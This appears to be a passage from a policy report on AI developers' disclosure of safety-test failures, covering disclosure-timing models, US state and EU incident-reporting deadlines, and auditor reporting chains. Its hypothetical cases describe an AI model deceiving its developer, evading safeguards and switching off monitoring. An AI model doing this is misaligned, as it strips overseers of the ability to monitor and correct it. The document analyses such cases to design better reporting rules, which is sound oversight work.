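Kim (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, treated unexplained short selling (bets that a share price will fall, beyond the level ordinary factors explain) as a sign that managers had bad news. Firms with more unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and in 8-K filings, which US companies use to report significant events. The pattern was weaker where firms ran a higher risk of lawsuits and stronger where managers had more reason to prop up the share price.

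The two studies use different indirect measures and their results agree, which makes the general claim fairly believable. But both cover ordinary listed companies. They would be hard to repeat for AI safety tests, because a failed test seldom causes a price reaction of its own and outsiders seldom learn when the developer ran it.

### Candid and sparing periods

A firm's openness may also change as a mandatory report approaches. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2022), in *The Kind of Silence*, model the time between two such reports, such as annual accounts. Managers receive news at random moments. At any time they are either candid, publishing all news immediately, or sparing, publishing only news above a threshold.

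If investors believe a firm is candid, they take its silence to mean that nothing has happened, but if they believe it discloses sparingly, they lower their valuation of it a little more each day it stays silent. Candour therefore raises a firm's valuation, except when the firm has to publish bad news, which lowers it.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski found that managers do best by being wholly candid or wholly sparing at any given time, and that with constant pay terms they switch at most once before the mandatory date. For a firm that starts out candid, the switch comes at the time $\theta$ that solves

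$$g(\theta) = \frac{\ln(1/\kappa)}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which news arrives, and $g(\theta)$ is the total markdown that a silent, sparing firm would have suffered by then. $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when managers gain more from the firm's current value relative to what they lose by being candid. Because the daily markdown shrinks over time, doubling the rate of news at least halves the candid period. If a firm starts out sparing, more frequent news lengthens the sparing period. A firm can stay candid throughout only when news is rare enough.

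Frontier developers test their models constantly, so they are high-news firms, for which the disclosure model predicts short periods of candour or long periods without it. Suppose the law requires a safety report every December. A developer that published unflattering results in February may have stopped by September, even though its managers and policies have not changed. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski use their result to question the idea that some managers are simply the honest type, and they suggest that investors consider the time left before the next required report as well as the firm's record.

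The model doesn't predict whether candour comes first or later, because the same pay terms and rate of news can support either equilibrium. A regulator could instead look for the switch, for example by noting when a developer stops disclosing poor results but continues to disclose good ones.

The model also assumes that no evidence of an undisclosed observation survives. Dated test logs would make that assumption false, and they change a developer's incentives in other ways.

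### How a bad result ages

Kolb and Zhou use their model of a system that switches at random between good and bad to work out what difference it makes whether evidence is dated. Nobody sees the switches. A successful repair might switch an AI model from bad to good, and an update that breaks a safeguard might switch it from good to bad. On a random day the developer receives one piece of hard evidence, which shows the system's state on that day. The developer can release the evidence immediately, later or never. At every moment it gains in proportion to the probability that outsiders assign to the system being good, and it values later gains less.

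Let $\lambda_0$ be the rate of switching from bad to good and $\lambda_1$ the rate from good to bad. If the evidence shows that the system was bad $a$ days ago, the probability that it is good now is

$$\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)a}\right).$$

Suppose a system switches from bad to good at a rate of 0.03 a day and from good to bad at 0.01 a day. On average, it then stays bad for about 33 days at a time and good for 100. In the long run, it is good 75 percent of the time.

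| Age of the result | Probability that the system is good now, after a bad result | The same, after a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 60 days | 0.68 | 0.77 |

A bad result severely harms the developer when it is fresh, but after 60 days it is only nine points worse than a good result of the same age. So a developer that can prove a bad result is old risks much less by publishing it.

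### When evidence carries a date

With timestamps, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the developer releases a good result immediately. Outsiders can see the result's age and will draw the same conclusion from it whenever it appears, so waiting would only keep their estimate lower until then.

The developer holds back a bad result until outsiders would think no less of the developer for publishing it than for staying silent. During the wait, the result ages, so outsiders would draw a milder conclusion from it. They also grow more suspicious of the silence, because a developer with a good result would have published it. After publishing, the developer is better off than if it had stayed silent, because outsiders no longer expect a good result and stop lowering their opinion of the developer for not producing one.

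The length of the wait depends on how soon outsiders expect the developer to have evidence. Suppose they start from the long-run estimate of 0.75 and expect evidence to arrive at a rate of 0.04 a day, or after 25 days on average. Kolb and Zhou's condition then reduces to

$$3e^{-x} = x-1, \qquad x = 0.04a,$$

which gives $x \approx 1.6$ and a delay of about 40 days. Other arrival rates give different delays.

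| Average time until outsiders expect evidence | Delay before a bad result comes out | Probability that the system is good by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 15 days | 0.34 |
| 25 days | 40 days | 0.60 |
| 100 days | 71 days | 0.71 |

When everyone knows that a developer tests intensively, it can hide less by staying silent, so its bad results come out sooner, while they still matter. For the same reason, a public register of tests makes developers more likely to disclose results at all.

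The delay doesn't depend on how impatient the developer is. A company rushing to launch and one with no launch planned would release the same dated result on the same day. This helps regulators, who can estimate how often a company tests more easily than how eager its managers are to launch.

None of this helps if the fault is permanent, because $\lambda_0$ is then zero and the formula gives a probability of zero however old the result is. The developer never volunteers the result, dated or not. A model whose weights anyone can download comes close to this case, because the developer can't repair the copies that other people already hold.

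### When it doesn't

If a result is undated, outsiders have to guess its age, and the developer can pass off an old good result as a new one. Suppose outsiders are already 90 percent confident in the system and expect good results to come out immediately, and the developer discounts the future at 1 percent a day. The developer will then delay a good result. By holding it for one day, the developer gives up 0.10, the difference between certainty and 0.90, but the result looks a day younger from then on, which is worth $0.01/(0.03+0.01+0.01) = 0.20$ in total.

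In general, delay pays if outsiders' initial confidence exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda_0+r}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1+r},$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. Here the threshold is 0.80. Oddly, it is the well-trusted developers that have a reason to stockpile good news, and their silence becomes harder to interpret as a result.

A developer eventually releases its stockpile of good results, and Kolb and Zhou trace how this happens when the bad state is permanent. A highly trusted developer first releases nothing, then releases what it has at random times and at an increasing rate, and finally publishes good results as they arrive. It can't release the whole stockpile on one announced day, because outsiders would assume that much of it was old, and a developer that waited a moment longer would seem to have new results. If the discount rate and the breakdown rate are both 0.01 a day, the developer starts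 with a silent phase only when initial confidence is above 0.75. At 0.50 or below, it publishes good results at once.

A missing date is more serious for bad results. The developer can't prove that its result is old, so publishing immediately lowers outsiders' estimate. The only benefit is that outsiders stop waiting for good news, and that benefit is spread over the future. Kolb and Zhou focus on developers impatient enough to publish good results immediately. They show that for any period, however long, a sufficiently impatient developer will release no bad evidence within it.

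If outsiders assume that any undated bad result is new, such a developer may never release one, because there is no longer an advantage to disclosing an old problem. If outsiders instead average over the possible ages, bad results can come out in bursts at regular intervals. Just after a burst, any bad result would look new, so the developer waits until the next one, when the result could plausibly be old. A regulator that saw a batch of old problems every few months might attribute the pattern to an orderly reporting routine rather than to the lack of dates.

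### What a dating rule can achieve

In this model, developers have little reason to resist a dating rule. Kolb and Zhou prove that a developer that doesn't yet have evidence expects the same payoff under any pattern of disclosure that outsiders correctly anticipate. Developers that later turn out to have bad evidence do at least as well on average with timestamps as under the burst pattern, because they can prove the evidence's age. The public gains because it learns how old each result is and often gets it earlier.

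The model leaves out things that would matter in practice. It allows only one piece of evidence, while real developers test repeatedly. Kolb and Zhou expect that bad results would still come out eventually with finitely many pieces of dated evidence, but they haven't proved it. The model also assumes the developer knows nothing about the system beyond that one result, whereas real engineers often know whether the repair worked. If the system never changed, dates would make no difference, because the developer would disclose good results at once and never disclose bad ones.

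A rule would also have to specify which date counts. Kolb and Zhou mention sales staff who wait until the next reporting period to close deals that are ready now. The recorded sale date is correct, but the customer wanted to buy earlier. A developer could do the same by running a test in March and signing the report in June. The rule would have to use the date of the test run, recorded with the model version, and someone other than the developer would need to be able to verify that date.

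Even then, a date only shows how late the evidence is, and getting it sooner requires a legal deadline. In a hypothetical case, a model fails a test on day 0 and goes on sale on day 20, and officials need the finding by day 13 to act before the launch. With the switching rates used here, if outsiders expect the developer to have evidence within five days, it would volunteer the dated result on day 15, two days too late. If they expect evidence to take 25 days, it would volunteer the result on day 40, 20 days after the model went on sale.

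## Choosing what starts a reporting deadline and how long it runs

A reporting deadline can make a developer disclose a bad result sooner than it otherwise would, if the law covers that kind of evidence and the due date leaves officials time to act. The frontier AI laws passed so far wouldn't cover the invented case, and even if they did, California's deadline would be too long.

### The deadlines in the legal texts

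Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have allowed 72 hours instead of 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the 72-hour limit among the controversial provisions that SB 53 left out.

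New York and Illinois chose a 72-hour reporting deadline. New York's RAISE Act originally required developers to report to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division (Willkie, 2025). Amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the whole text with one close to California's law and moved the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The amendments also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

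New York's amended reporting rule, *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), starts the 72-hour deadline when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists only reasonable belief as a trigger. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

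Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the limits as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest limit is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). A developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

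| Rule | In force | What starts the deadline | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Since January 2026 | Discovery | 15 days (24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent) | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | From January 2027 | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours (24 hours if imminent) | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
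| Illinois | From January 2027 | Reasonable belief | 72 hours (24 hours if imminent) | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Since August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Awareness, including reasonable suspicion | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

The EU dates come from ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

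All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The public can expect only a yearly summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. As Ding described, confidentiality keeps rivals from learning of a dangerous capability and speeding up, but it also prevents anyone outside government from noticing a missing report. None of the three statutes sets a deadline for officials to review the reports they receive.

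### Whether a failed test counts

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
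- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

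Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it leaves out the evidence a safety team is most likely to have. In the invented case, staff ran a test on day 0 to see whether the new model would evade its safeguards, and it did. The test was designed to elicit evasion, so the result isn't a critical safety incident in any of the three states, and the developer never has to report it as one. Summaries of the laws can mislead on this point. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the deception clause without mentioning the exclusion for such tests.

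The exclusion makes sense because developers would have a reason to stop trying to provoke bad behaviour if every success were a reportable incident. Matthews and Postlewaite identified this problem with mandatory disclosure. But the exclusion also makes the reporting duty depend on the purpose of the test. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the model had deceived its monitors during a routine coding exercise, so a developer can shrink its reporting duty by describing more of its tests as tests for deception.

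The EU Code also limits serious incidents to harms that have already happened, such as damage to health, property or infrastructure, so a failed test that hurt nobody would not count.

Officials might still learn of the result from another document. In all three states, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time it releases a model, which is day 20 here. EU signatories must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting it on the market, so a report on day 19 would comply. The state laws also require summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a model's internal use. If staff never write the day-0 result into a formal assessment, the developer may have nothing to summarise.

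LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law protects certain employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to the public, but does not require the company itself to report that danger to the Office of Emergency Services. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says one of California's remaining tasks is to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

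### When the report would be due

Suppose instead that the model deceived its developer and switched off some monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work, and that the danger was serious enough to qualify. The dates are the same. Staff have reason to believe this happened on day 4 and confirm it on day 10, and the launch is on day 20. For the EU rows, suppose the model also caused the kind of harm named.

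| Rule | Due if the deadline starts on day 4 | Due if it starts on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Day 19 | Day 25 |
| New York or Illinois, 72 hours | Day 7 | Day 13 |
| EU Code, infrastructure, 2 days | Day 6 | Day 12 |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | Day 9 | Day 15 |

If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, a developer in California can launch on day 20 and lawfully report on day 25. Even if discovery meant the first alarming log on day 0, the report would be due on day 15. That is five days before the launch, which is two days too late for officials who need a week to respond.

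If the law allows $D$ days and officials need $H$ days, a report filed on the last permitted day helps only when the launch is at least $D+H$ days after the trigger. With $H = 7$, that minimum is 22 days in California and 10 in New York or Illinois. The 24-hour rule probably wouldn't help, because it would be hard to show that a model still inside the company posed an imminent risk of death.

New York's wording is ambiguous about which event starts the deadline. The report is due within 72 hours of a determination "or" within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, and the statute doesn't add "whichever is earlier". The obvious purpose is to stop developers from postponing the determination, which makes the report due on day 7. A developer's lawyers could still argue that a report on day 13 meets the determination deadline. Illinois has no such alternative, so the report is due there on day 7.

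### What can start a deadline, and how developers can get round it

The earliest trigger is first suspicion, which in the invented case is day 0. This trigger leaves the most time to act but produces the most false alarms. A developer can avoid having suspicions on record by raising the score at which its testing software flags a result, or by telling staff to discuss odd results in person. It can also report every oddity so that officials overlook the one that matters.

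Reasonable belief is harder to manipulate because it depends on what facts the developer has learned, so the developer can't postpone it by refusing to draw a conclusion. Its weakness is that a company's knowledge may be split among its employees. One team may have the test logs while another has the complaints from staff who use the model, and neither may know enough alone. The state laws refer to the developer learning the facts but don't specify whose knowledge counts. A drafter could fix this by treating the company as knowing everything its safety, security and compliance staff collectively know.

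When the trigger is confirmation, a developer can always order one more repeat of the test. If it confirms on day $c$ and plans to launch on day $L$, its report is due after the launch whenever

$$c > L - D.$$

A short deadline makes a weak trigger harder to abuse. In the invented case, the launch is on day 20, so a developer with a 15-day deadline can report after the launch if it confirms after day 5. Its staff finish the checks on day 10 without stalling. With a 72-hour deadline, the developer would have to drag out the checks past day 17, a week longer than they needed, and the test logs would show the delay.

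Officials also need to know when the deadline started. All three state laws require the reporting form to include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, though Illinois requires only the first three in the developer's own report. None requires the date the developer discovered the incident, so an official who opens a report 25 days after the incident would have to investigate to find out whether it was late. The form should require the dates of the first alarming log, the first internal message about it, and the confirmation, with copies of the records.

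If release starts the deadline, the developer chooses the date. It can keep using a model internally and delay the public launch. It can also let selected outside companies try the model, because the state laws don't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. It can also avoid a new report by describing an update as too small to be a "substantially modified version", which would need its own.

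Under a fixed calendar, a developer can't control when its report is due, but it can still choose when to test. A developer that files on March 31 can run its riskiest tests on April 1 and have three months before the next report. Even without such planning, the average wait is about 45 days if filing dates are 91 days apart and fall at random relative to the test. The chance that a filing date falls between confirmation on day 10 and the officials' cut-off on day 13 is 3 in 91, or about 3 percent.

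A large developer in California may replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries with any other "reasonable" one by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the responsible state office must agree to the change. New York's rule is safer, because a developer that picks its own dates could schedule each summary for just after a launch.

### Release dates or a fixed calendar

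Tying safety reports to releases is convenient because developers already test models and publish documentation before a launch, but it has serious drawbacks. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so they finish anything required beforehand quickly, whether or not they do it well. Safety researchers may also spend the weeks before a launch on paperwork instead of examining the model.

A deadline that starts at release can also start too late. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and in that time the model could sabotage the developer's work or be stolen. If the developer never releases the model, the report never comes due. This matters most when in-house models are far more capable than public ones. A release-based deadline may even encourage a developer to keep its strongest models private, and it can lead staff to think a model is harmless until customers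 have it.

A rule could instead require a report every quarter, or within about a month of each release. The quarterly report could also cover unreleased models that are much more capable than the public ones, once the company has used them internally for a set period. The company could have a few months' grace so that it wouldn't have to reveal its next product.

A report due on a fixed calendar date may arrive after the model has done its damage. Supporters of a calendar can reply that the report on the last model is evidence about the next one. That works if capabilities grow gradually and safeguards have some margin, ideally enough to handle the models a company might have six months later. If progress speeds up, the reports have to come more often. The reply looks weaker now that one quarter can span two generations of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was preparing to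 release GPT-6.1 Astra by September.

Starting the reporting duty when a company first uses a model internally would catch dangers earlier, but it would make the rush worse. The start of internal use is also hard to define when training and use overlap. Companies would also fight any rule that made them describe unreleased products in public.

These objections apply mainly to long written assessments, which benefit from calendar deadlines because they take weeks to do properly. Staff can describe an alarming result in a page, and the report becomes less useful if they wait until the end of the quarter, so its deadline should start when the result is found. The release date is still useful as a final check, because the developer can sign a statement before launch that it has no unreported findings. Such a statement takes little time to write and is risky to sign falsely.

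### Evidence on short and long deadlines

In the United States, drug manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it, the same limit as in California's rule. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. Roughly one in ten was late, and reports were more likely to be late when the patient had died.

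Nine in ten reports came in on time, but the late ones were disproportionately about the most serious events. This could be because deaths take longer to investigate or because companies are slower to report what hurts them most. The share of events not reported on time is probably higher than one in ten, since the study could count only reports that eventually arrived.

An AI developer could report late more easily than a drug company can. The drug deadline usually starts when a doctor or patient contacts the manufacturer, so someone outside the company knows the date. With an internal safety test, only the developer may know it. California's 15-day deadline would therefore probably produce worse compliance than the drug rule, unless developers have to record their tests in a log they can't edit. The study doesn't show whether a shorter deadline would have brought reports in sooner, because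 every company had the same one.

Software security offers evidence about deadlines that have a consequence when missed. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell the vendor privately and publish later. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally gave vendors 45 days before publishing. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

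Suppose a vendor has a 1 percent chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret. The average wait for a patch is then 100 days. If the daily chance rises to 2.5 percent, the average wait falls to 40 days.

The comparison with AI is limited because Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors repaired flaws that outsiders already knew about, whereas a reporting deadline is meant to reveal something that only the developer knows. Their result applies best to an outside evaluator that has found a fault and can publish it on a fixed date whatever the developer does. CERT's 45 days were for writing a patch, and a developer doesn't need that long to tell a regulator that a patch is necessary, which suggests giving developers less time to report a fault than to fix it.

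Neither study identifies the best number of days. The strongest argument for 72 hours over 15 days is that the state laws require little in the first report. A developer can write down the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description in an afternoon. The extra time would help the developer investigate, but it can do that after reporting.

### Reports that turn out to be wrong

Early reports will sometimes be false alarms, which take up officials' time and may lead them to restrict a safe model. If one leaks, it could damage the developer or provoke a rival. After enough false alarms, officials may stop reading reports carefully.

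How sure should a developer be before it reports? Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is real, $B$ the harm officials can prevent by hearing of a real danger now instead of after confirmation, and $F$ the cost of a false report. Reporting now is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)F$, which means

$$p > \frac{F}{B+F}.$$

If a false report does as much harm as a timely warning prevents, the developer should report once the finding is more likely real than not. If the warning prevents nine times as much harm as a false report does, a 10 percent chance that the finding is real is enough. "Reasonable belief" is vague, and a regulator could make it more precise by publishing examples of test results it would expect developers to report.

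Two-stage reporting reduces the burden of a false alarm. The developer first sends a short confidential notice marked as unconfirmed, then follows with the full report. After the notice, officials might only need to assign someone to the case and ask for the logs. If that lowers $F$ from $B$ to $B/4$, the threshold falls from 50 percent to 20 percent, and officials can receive evidence several days earlier under the same rule.

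The EU Code already works in stages. After the first report, the developer sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that reported a cybersecurity breach on day 9 and resolved it on day 50 would have to send an update by day 37 and the final report by day 110. A developer can't avoid reporting by declaring the incident unresolved, because it would have to keep sending updates.

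The state laws set a deadline for the first report but don't require a follow-up. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so it could send three vague sentences on time and nothing afterwards.

Companies may hesitate to put an unconfirmed fault in writing because someone could use it against them later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has said reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The Commission wants developers to keep track of warning signs because the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of an incident.

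Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, providers may file an incomplete first report. Until they have informed the authorities of an incident, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into its cause. Engineers usually want to fix a fault at once, so this restriction gives the company a reason to report quickly.

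For a launch like the one in the invented case, a workable rule might combine these parts:

1. Staff log every alarming result on the day of the test, including results from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.
2. The developer sends a confidential notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that the danger is real. That is day 7.
3. The full report is due 15 days after the reasonable belief or seven days before launch, whichever is earlier. That is the earlier of day 19 and day 13, so day 13.
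4. The developer may not launch until officials have had the full report for seven days, unless they clear it sooner.
5. Every quarter, the developer lists the alarming results that it logged but didn't report, with its reasons.

The waiting period in step 4 reverses the incentive to stall. If staff took until day 16 to finish the report, the launch would slip to day 23, so managers who care about the launch date would want the checks done quickly. However, a false alarm can delay a safe model by a few days. The quarterly list helps with developers that never admit to a reasonable belief, since officials can pick entries from it and ask for the logs. Because step 1 makes failed tests reportable, the rule also has to require the tests, or developers could avoid all five steps by not testing.

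## Deciding who reports to the regulator: one chain or several routes

A short deadline achieves little if the finding must pass through several parties who can each delay it. In the invented case, suppose the developer's safety staff must send their finding to the internal compliance team, which sends it to an outside auditor, which sends it to the regulator. The law could instead give the auditor its own copy of the evidence and let it report to the regulator without waiting for the compliance team. This choice affects when the regulator receives the finding, and sometimes whether it receives it at all.

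### How a cautious auditor can block a chain

Putting a cautious auditor after a developer and compliance team that both favour deployment can stop some evidence from reaching the regulator, as a model in Squintani's (2025) *Strategic Disclosure in Networks* shows. In the model, an expert knows the truth and sends hard evidence along a chain of people, any of whom can stop it. The decision maker at the end sees either the evidence or nothing. Squintani proved that all the evidence gets through if everyone in the chain wants to move the decision in the same direction, but some never does if the chain contains a bias reversal, meaning that some members want to push the decision up and others want to push it down.

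If the developer, the compliance team and the auditor all want lighter restrictions than the facts justify, the regulator can deter them from withholding results by assuming the worst whenever it hears nothing, since silence then brings the tightest restrictions. But a cautious auditor wants tighter restrictions than the facts justify, so it might stop a reassuring result from reaching the regulator to trigger that assumption. Assuming the best instead would deter the auditor but reward the developer for withholding bad results, so no single response to silence deters both.

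For example, suppose danger is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and the regulator sets restrictions equal to the danger it expects. The developer and the compliance team have a bias of −2, so when the danger is 9, they want restrictions of 7. The auditor has a bias of +1. Let $s$ be the restrictions the regulator imposes when it hears nothing.

- The developer and the compliance team prefer silence when the danger is between $s$ and $s+4$, because $s$ is then closer to what they want than the truth is.
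- The auditor prefers silence when the danger is between $s-2$ and $s$, for the same reason.

The regulator's response to silence must also equal the average danger of the results it never receives, and only $s = 8$ satisfies this. The developer's side then stops results between 8 and 10, the auditor stops results between 6 and 8, and the average of everything they stop is 8. The regulator never sees the most dangerous 40 percent of results and treats a 6 the same as a 10.

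| Bias of developer and compliance team | Bias of auditor | Results that never arrive | Restrictions after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | None | 10 |
| −2 | +0.25 | 9 to 10 | 9.5 |
| −2 | +1 | 6 to 10 | 8 |
| −1 | +2 | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| −3 | +3 | All | 5 |

The width of the blocked range is four times the smaller of the two biases, so a nearly neutral auditor does little damage. Once both biases exceed 2.5, nothing gets through. When the developer's side is more biased than the auditor, which is probably the usual case, the blocked results are the dangerous ones. Rearranging the chain or adding moderate reviewers doesn't help, because only the most biased member on each side matters. Squintani recommends a line of people ordered by their preferences, but only for groups such as politicians, in which anyone may turn out to hold the evidence or make the decision.

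The model doesn't justify choosing auditors who side with developers, because it assumes that everyone knows the evidence exists and knows each party's bias. If the regulator isn't sure that a test took place, a developer and a friendly auditor can hide a bad result together, as in Dye's model. Squintani also finds that an intermediary never improves on the expert reporting directly, but that is because the model assumes the evidence is sound, and an auditor's main job is to check whether it is.

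In the same model, the parties have a reason to settle reporting terms early. Each party's expected loss is the square of its bias plus the regulator's average remaining uncertainty, measured as variance. With a developer bias of −2 and an auditor bias of +1, blocked results add 0.53 to everyone's expected loss, raising the developer's from 4 to 4.53 and the auditor's from 1 to 1.53. Before the test, they would all therefore prefer an arrangement that passes every result to the regulator, but once there is a result, whoever gains by blocking it will no longer agree.

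### Showing who stopped the evidence

Buhai built a model of disclosure over time on Squintani's result. In the May 2026 revision, Buhai limits the blocking result to chains in which outsiders can't identify who stopped the evidence. If a public register shows who holds the sealed file, the regulator can adjust its response to the holder, assuming a danger of 10 while the developer or the compliance team has the file and 0 while the cautious auditor has it. Whoever withholds the file is then worse off for doing so. A dated receipt for each handover could therefore get evidence through a chain without replacing any of its members.

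However, the regulator has to be right about each holder's bias. Suppose it believes the auditor is cautious, but the auditor sides with the developer because it wants to be hired again. At a danger of 3, the developer wants restrictions of 1. If the auditor withholds that result, the regulator will assume a danger of 0 and impose no restrictions, which the developer prefers to the restrictions of 3 that disclosure would bring. A regulator that is unsure of an auditor's bias shouldn't treat the auditor's silence as reassuring, and its uncertainty will be greatest when the developer pays the auditor.

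Concern for reputation can also get evidence through a chain with a bias reversal, though not necessarily in time. In Buhai's model, the holder of a file decides at each review whether to pass it on or keep it sealed. Keeping it sealed at a known review date, called retention, harms the holder's reputation, while the benefit of hiding the file shrinks as the file ages. Suppose the benefit starts at 8 and halves every 14 days, and the reputational harm is 2. After 28 days, the benefit no longer exceeds the harm, and the holder passes the file on at its next review. If the harm were 4, the benefit would stop exceeding it after 14 days.

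A chain reports only as fast as its most reluctant member, so an auditor with a lot of reputation to lose can't make up for a compliance team with little to lose. In the invented case, the model goes on sale on day 20, so a guarantee that starts on day 28 comes too late for the officials deciding about the launch.

### Giving the auditor its own route

Suppose the compliance team reviews its open files every 30 days on average and the auditor every 7 days, both at random times. Each passes the finding on at its first review after receiving it. In the chain, the finding waits an average of 30 days with the compliance team and then 7 with the auditor, for a total of 37 days.

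Now suppose the developer gives them both a copy on the same day, and each can report to the regulator. The regulator receives the finding as soon as either one reviews it. The two daily rates add up to $1/30 + 1/7 \approx 0.176$, so the average wait is $1/0.176$, or about 5.7 days.

In the invented case, staff have reason to believe the result on day 4, and officials need it by day 13. If staff hand it over on day 4, officials get it nine days before they need it.

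| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance that it arrives by day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance team, then auditor | 37 days | 12% |
| Auditor only, with its own copy | 7 days | 72% |
| Compliance team and auditor in parallel | 5.7 days | 80% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from no longer making the auditor wait for the compliance team. Giving the compliance team its own route saves only another 1.3 days, although it also provides a backup. If reviews came at regular intervals instead of at random, the averages would fall to 18.5 days for the chain and 3.2 days for the parallel routes, so the comparison would be much the same.

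In the chain, the auditor already reports to the regulator, but it sees only evidence that has first passed through the compliance team. If a law let auditors contact the regulator at any time but left the compliance team to decide what the auditors saw, the average wait would still be 37 days. "Direct reporting" therefore has to include direct access to the developer's test logs.

The assumption that everyone reports at the first review is optimistic. If the compliance team never passes on bad results, none reach the regulator through the chain, while an auditor with its own copy still takes 7 days to report them. If each party independently passes on 80 percent of bad results, 64 percent reach the regulator through the chain and 96 percent through parallel routes. The figure for parallel routes would be lower in practice, because the same developer can put pressure on both parties, so their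 decisions won't be fully independent.

Buhai proves a more general version for two intermediaries with the same bias but different reputational stakes. The decision maker does better with parallel routes than with a chain, even after paying for the extra links, if the intermediaries' stakes differ enough and the facts change slowly enough. Applying this to AI, Buhai suggests that outside auditors with strong reputations should be able to bypass a slow compliance team.

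Banking offers some evidence from practice. In *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Regulators*, Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2021) surveyed the European Central Bank and all 28 national bank regulators in the European Union about rules that require bank auditors to report to them. They compared countries and years with different rules and found that auditor reporting made banks less risky but also had drawbacks, including higher audit fees and less lending.

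The study is encouraging, but it measured how risky banks were, not how early regulators heard about problems. Some of the reduction in risk may also have come from banks that were already safe, which would be little benefit for the lost lending. Bank regulators also had long experience of reading auditors' reports, which a new AI office would lack.

### Two copies of one record

When two parties hold copies of the same file, the regulator can learn about one copy from what happens to the other. Suppose a public register shows that a test result exists, that the compliance team and the auditor both have certified copies, and when each reviews it. Everyone knows that the compliance team releases results showing a danger below 5 and keeps the rest sealed. If the team reviews this result and keeps it sealed, the regulator infers that the danger is between 5 and 10 and raises its estimate from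 5 to 7.5. The auditor's copy contains the same result, so the new estimate applies to that copy too, even before the auditor has done anything.

In Buhai's notation, if $K$ is the set of results still possible and $I_j$ is the set that party $j$ would keep sealed, then after $j$ retains the file the possible results are

$$K \cap I_j.$$

Suppose the auditor publishes any result below 4 or above 8 and retains the rest for further checks. If the compliance team and the auditor both retain their copies of the file, the regulator knows that the danger is between 5 and 8 without opening either copy. If they had run unrelated tests, the regulator would have learned nothing about the auditor's result from the compliance team's decision to retain its own.

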